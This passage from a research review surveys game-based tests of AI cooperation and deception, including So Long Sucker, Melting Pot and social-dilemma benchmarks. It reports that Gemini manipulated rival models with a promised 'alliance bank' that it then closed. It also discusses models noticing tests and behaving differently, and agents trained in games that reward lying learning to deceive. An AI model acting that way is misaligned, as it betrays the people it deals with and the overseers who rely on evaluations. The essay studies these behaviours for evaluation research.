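Gemini's behaviour also changed with its opponents. Against other models, it offered to keep their chips safe in an "alliance bank" and then closed the bank. In 16 games among four copies of Gemini, no player mentioned such a bank, and the copies referred to a fair rotation of turns 377 times. The post also reports that each copy won about 25% of these games. This adds little, because the four copies' win rates must average 25% however they treat each other.

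In the follow-up, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, people finished 605 games, each against three models, and won 88.4% of them. Gemini 3 Flash won only 3.7% of its games against people. Players finished only about a tenth of the sessions they started, so some may have left when they were losing. The follow-up rejects this possibility because only 0.7% of those who left after at least one turn had already been eliminated, but players can tell they are losing before they are eliminated. Even so, Gemini's success against three other models was a poor predictor of its results against people.

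### A version small enough to train on

Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, trained small neural networks on the game from scratch. They removed negotiation to make the game "more tractable", a reason designers rarely state in writing. In the simplified game, an agent has only ten possible actions, and by their formula, 509 numbers describe the state when there are six piles and five chips per player.

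After 10,000 games, the trained agents averaged 102 to 108 points out of a possible 200 or so, while random play averaged −9. The trained agents still made some illegal moves. The reward depends only on whether a move is legal and how late in the game it comes, so an agent can score well and still lose. Without negotiation, agents also cannot make or break promises. Sharan and Adak call the game a "negotiation-aware benchmark", but their scores mainly measure how well the agents had learned the rules.

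### Wording and familiar games

The evidence is mixed on how much a prompt's wording changes the way a model plays a game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to whether the prompt described, for example, a casual friendship or a diplomatic relationship. Llama 2 and GPT-4 reasoned better about the structure of the game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) rewrote a public goods game as a story about a community project. Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated, and o1-mini contributed somewhat more than before but still much less than Llama.

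In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the prompt described how much models had in common with their partner. Models cooperated less when it described differences instead of similarities, while changing the size of the payoffs had little effect. A designer therefore has to try several wordings before attributing a result to the incentives.

Familiarity with the game is harder to rule out. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) points out that the solutions of the classic games appear thousands of times in training text. Some researchers also train models on these games directly, as in *GIFT* (2026), which uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. *CHBench* (2025) argues that nothing leaks from training, because a classic game is a class with many possible payoffs. Varying the payoffs does prevent a model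 from relying on memorised numbers, but the model can still recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma and recall that the textbook answer is to defect.

Models seem to do more than recite their training data. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments played in distinct styles and adapted to opponents they could not have met in training. Designers can also make recitation less likely by generating new games at random or choosing an obscure one. The research organisation Epoch AI chose the card game Earthborne Rangers partly for this reason.

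A designer can also hide a familiar game inside a realistic story, but the story may lose the game's incentives. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, asked paid workers and a version of GPT-3 to write scenarios with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Only 58% of the workers' scenarios were usable, even after editing, and only 34% of the model's were. The scenarios were also hard to judge, with a false positive rate as high as 85%.

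Newer models appear to write better scenarios. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,816 scenarios based on six simple games. In one scenario, two rival states must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. GPT-5.1 also checked the scenarios, and 1,535 were kept. When two people sorted 30 of these by type of game, they agreed on 26. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the same model both wrote and screened the scenarios.

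### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

Cobben and colleagues then measured how often 15 models chose the action that was best for both sides combined. The table shows four of these models, all of which now have stronger successors.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 79% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 63% |
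| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% | 46% |

Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, looks more cooperative than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. This fits Tilli's warning about weak strategists, although Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model, had the highest score. GPT-5.2 cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Stag Hunt, the reverse of what a player guided by its own incentives would do.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests more directly whether models respond to the stakes. It uses a game in which a group must collect enough contributions to avert a shared risk. Suppose each member has 40 points, and the group reaches its target only if everyone gives 20. If the group falls short, there is a probability r that members lose all their remaining points. When all the others give their share, a member who also gives keeps 20 points, and one who gives nothing keeps 40(1 − r) on average,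 so giving is better only if r is above 1/2. At r = 0, giving leaves the member 20 points worse off.

Most of the models gave about the fair share at every level of risk, even when there was none. When the researchers asked separately which choice was better, several models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount. Tilli attributes such cooperation to strategic incompetence, but these models understood the incentives. Her practical conclusion still holds, because one could not tell from their contributions how they behave when cooperation matters.

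Other studies find large differences between models. In *SODE* (2026), models trained to reason at length generally treated generous and extortionate opponents differently, though Olmo hardly did. Among models without such training, Gemma treated both much the same, and Llama tended to cooperate more with the extortionate one. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models cooperated more than people did, even when the researchers renamed the moves "blue" and "yellow".

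The models in *CoopEval* mostly defected when nothing supported cooperation, but they were prompted to maximize their own points. If a test bed uses only one instruction, its results can't show whether a model is acting out of habit or following that instruction.

### Do models notice the test?

Cobben and colleagues also had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the written reasoning of ten models for signs that a model had noticed the test and changed its behaviour to pass. It found such signs in 0.34% of samples on average, and in no more than 2% of any one model's samples.

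This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only what the models wrote. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and *When Agents Lie* gives reasons to doubt that models' written plans explain their actions. Tilli cites several studies in which models behaved differently when they recognised an evaluation. She considers the risk greatest in scenarios unlike anything models are currently used for, and most of the games in this field are of that kind. Researchers could get stronger evidence by running the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing the models' behaviour.

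### Testing one property at a time

Tilli proposes that researchers study single properties of agents instead of judging whole games. They would establish how a property affects the outcome when agents interact, and separately measure how far a given agent has it. Her list of properties, which grew out of a 2025 workshop, covers much of what trust, deception and commitment require. It includes whether an agent can judge others' trustworthiness, keeps commitments even when that leaves it worse off, can make its promises credible, and can deceive. She separates what an agent can do from what it tends to do, since a model may be good at lying but rarely lie.

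Testing one property with many unrelated tasks makes the wording of any single task matter less. To measure whether a model keeps its word, for example, a researcher could offer it increasing gains for breaking a promise, first in a trading task and then in a scheduling task. *EconEvals* (2025) takes a similar approach with its "litmus tests", which measure how a model balances conflicting objectives in simplified decisions.

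Tilli acknowledges that earlier results may become obsolete if researchers overlook a key property or define it badly. She therefore keeps a role for simulated games, in which researchers would predict the outcome from the agents' properties, then run the game to see whether they were right.

### Melting Pot: testing with strangers

Agents may also learn only their training partners' habits. Melting Pot, the collection of environments that includes Hidden Agenda, addresses this weakness. Agapiou and colleagues warn that researchers can mistake agents' growing familiarity with their partners for progress.

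*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test in which agents play with others they have never met. The agents can first train in the same game for as long as their designers like. The score is the average reward of the tested agents, excluding the unfamiliar players. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 games and about 85 test scenarios of three kinds.

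- In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority. The scenario shows whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to fit in with the strangers' conventions.
- In universalization mode, copies of a single agent fill every place, which shows what happens if everyone behaves as it does.

The researchers trained the strangers with reinforcement learning, which saves labour. They rewarded each one for the behaviour they wanted and used short programs to combine simple behaviours. In Cleanup, for instance, one kind cleans the river only if others do.

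These tests revealed a weakness that was not visible in training scores. In a version of the Stag Hunt, some agents trained on a shared reward did as well as selfish ones during training. Among strangers, their scores fell closer to those of random play, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors exploited them. In Cleanup, however, only agents with a shared reward learned to do clearly better than random play, so neither unconditional cooperation nor selfishness was enough for the whole collection.

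### What later work found

Twenty-three teams entered a 2023 Melting Pot contest that tested their agents with unfamiliar partners in 51 scenarios they had not seen. Contestants could still specialise, and the winner had written fixed rules for particular games. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results in *Beyond the high score* to find out which abilities the entries had.

The organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it required. Tešić and colleagues used seven of these labels and treated an entry's expected score as the product of seven probabilities, one for each ability. Suppose an entry's probability is 0.95 for each ability that a scenario does not require, and 0.5 for reciprocity when it is required. Its expected score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, in a scenario that requires none of the seven abilities, and 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.37, in one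 that requires only reciprocity.

The top entries stood out mainly by doing well in scenarios that required none of these abilities. Some lower-ranked entries seemed better at reciprocity and following conventions. A high rank in this cooperation contest therefore partly reflected general competence.

The analysis also shows how serious Tilli's problem of definition can be. The organisers had used 16 labels, but "partner choice", "time pressure" and "ostracism" applied to exactly the same scenarios, so no analysis could separate their effects. Tešić and colleagues also dropped every label that was not associated with lower scores. For several entries, the remaining labels predicted the results poorly.

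Researchers can also use the Melting Pot games without the test scenarios, which place agents among strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024) did this, training and testing agents on the same four games. It also gave each agent the sum of all agents' rewards, which removed the conflict of interest.

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Their 2024 contest used five situations described in text, such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike and forming an alliance between villages. To make the contest fair and affordable, they required all 25 teams to build their agents around the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

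The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat the baseline, a standard "rational agent". Scores were lower in scenarios that required persuasion or negotiation. Several participants said that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had fitted their designs to those scenarios. Far stronger models exist now, so the average is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

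### What the Cooperative AI Foundation asks of test beds

*Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists five requirements. These concern what researchers can learn from an environment, whereas Dafoe and colleagues' four demands mostly concern what an agent can learn from it.

- **Scale:** the test bed should handle a realistic number of agents with varied tools and knowledge.
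- **Fidelity:** it should capture the behaviour of leading AI agents instead of rough abstractions.
- **External validity:** researchers should be able to say under which real conditions its results hold.
- **Safety:** they should be able to study dangerous group behaviour without letting it escape.
- **Reproducibility:** they should be able to compare different methods.

The foundation mentions a trade-off between scale and fidelity, since running many leading models is expensive. Testing with varied partners multiplies the cost. Ten models can fill the four places of So Long Sucker in 715 combinations, even ignoring the seating order, and playing each combination 20 times would take 14,300 games. The foundation suggests using smaller models that imitate the large ones. But researchers would have to show that an imitation breaks its promises in the same situations as the original, which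 they can only learn by testing the original.

Fidelity also conflicts with reproducibility. When Cobben and colleagues repeated some of their runs, they had to leave out Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro because the providers had withdrawn them. Researchers can rerun an open model such as Gemma 2 for years, but it will resemble the leading models less and less.

Publishing every scenario helps others repeat an experiment, but it also lets developers train on the scenarios, which weakens external validity. Keeping some scenarios secret, as Melting Pot's contest did, reduces this problem until the organisers release them. Making a test safe can also weaken external validity. A sandbox with simulated bank accounts and customers protects real ones, but a model may infer from any flaw in the simulation that nothing is at stake. To check external validity, researchers need records of how agents behave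 in actual use, and the foundation invites proposals for using such data.

### Does rewarding deception teach it?

The agents may also be dangerous. An agent trained in an environment that rewards deception may learn to deceive, as the learner in Pittaras's food game did.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) grades research on deceptive AI by risk and puts deception confined to a game at the lowest level. One of its examples is Solly, a program that plays a bidding game and deceives its opponents about its hand. Solly can only bid or challenge, each game starts afresh, and its method does not extend beyond small groups, so it cannot deceive anyone about anything except its hand.

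This is a good reply for programs like Solly, but it does not cover language models, which use the same words inside and outside a game. *GIFT* trains language models on games so that the skills will carry over to other tasks. If strategic reasoning carries over, deception may too. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model in a game that rewards lying and another in a version that does not, then comparing how honest the two are in ordinary work.

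Testing a finished model is less risky than training one, because playing the game does not change the model. Testing can also reveal deception that already exists. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, the first article on the So Long Sucker experiment, reports that Gemini's manipulation appeared without any training for the game, so avoiding such games would not have made Gemini more honest. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, which describes the Werewolf test in Game Arena, reports that such games are also useful to security researchers. The risk returns if developers train later models on transcripts of successful lies, so anyone who publishes such transcripts should label them clearly enough for developers to filter them out.
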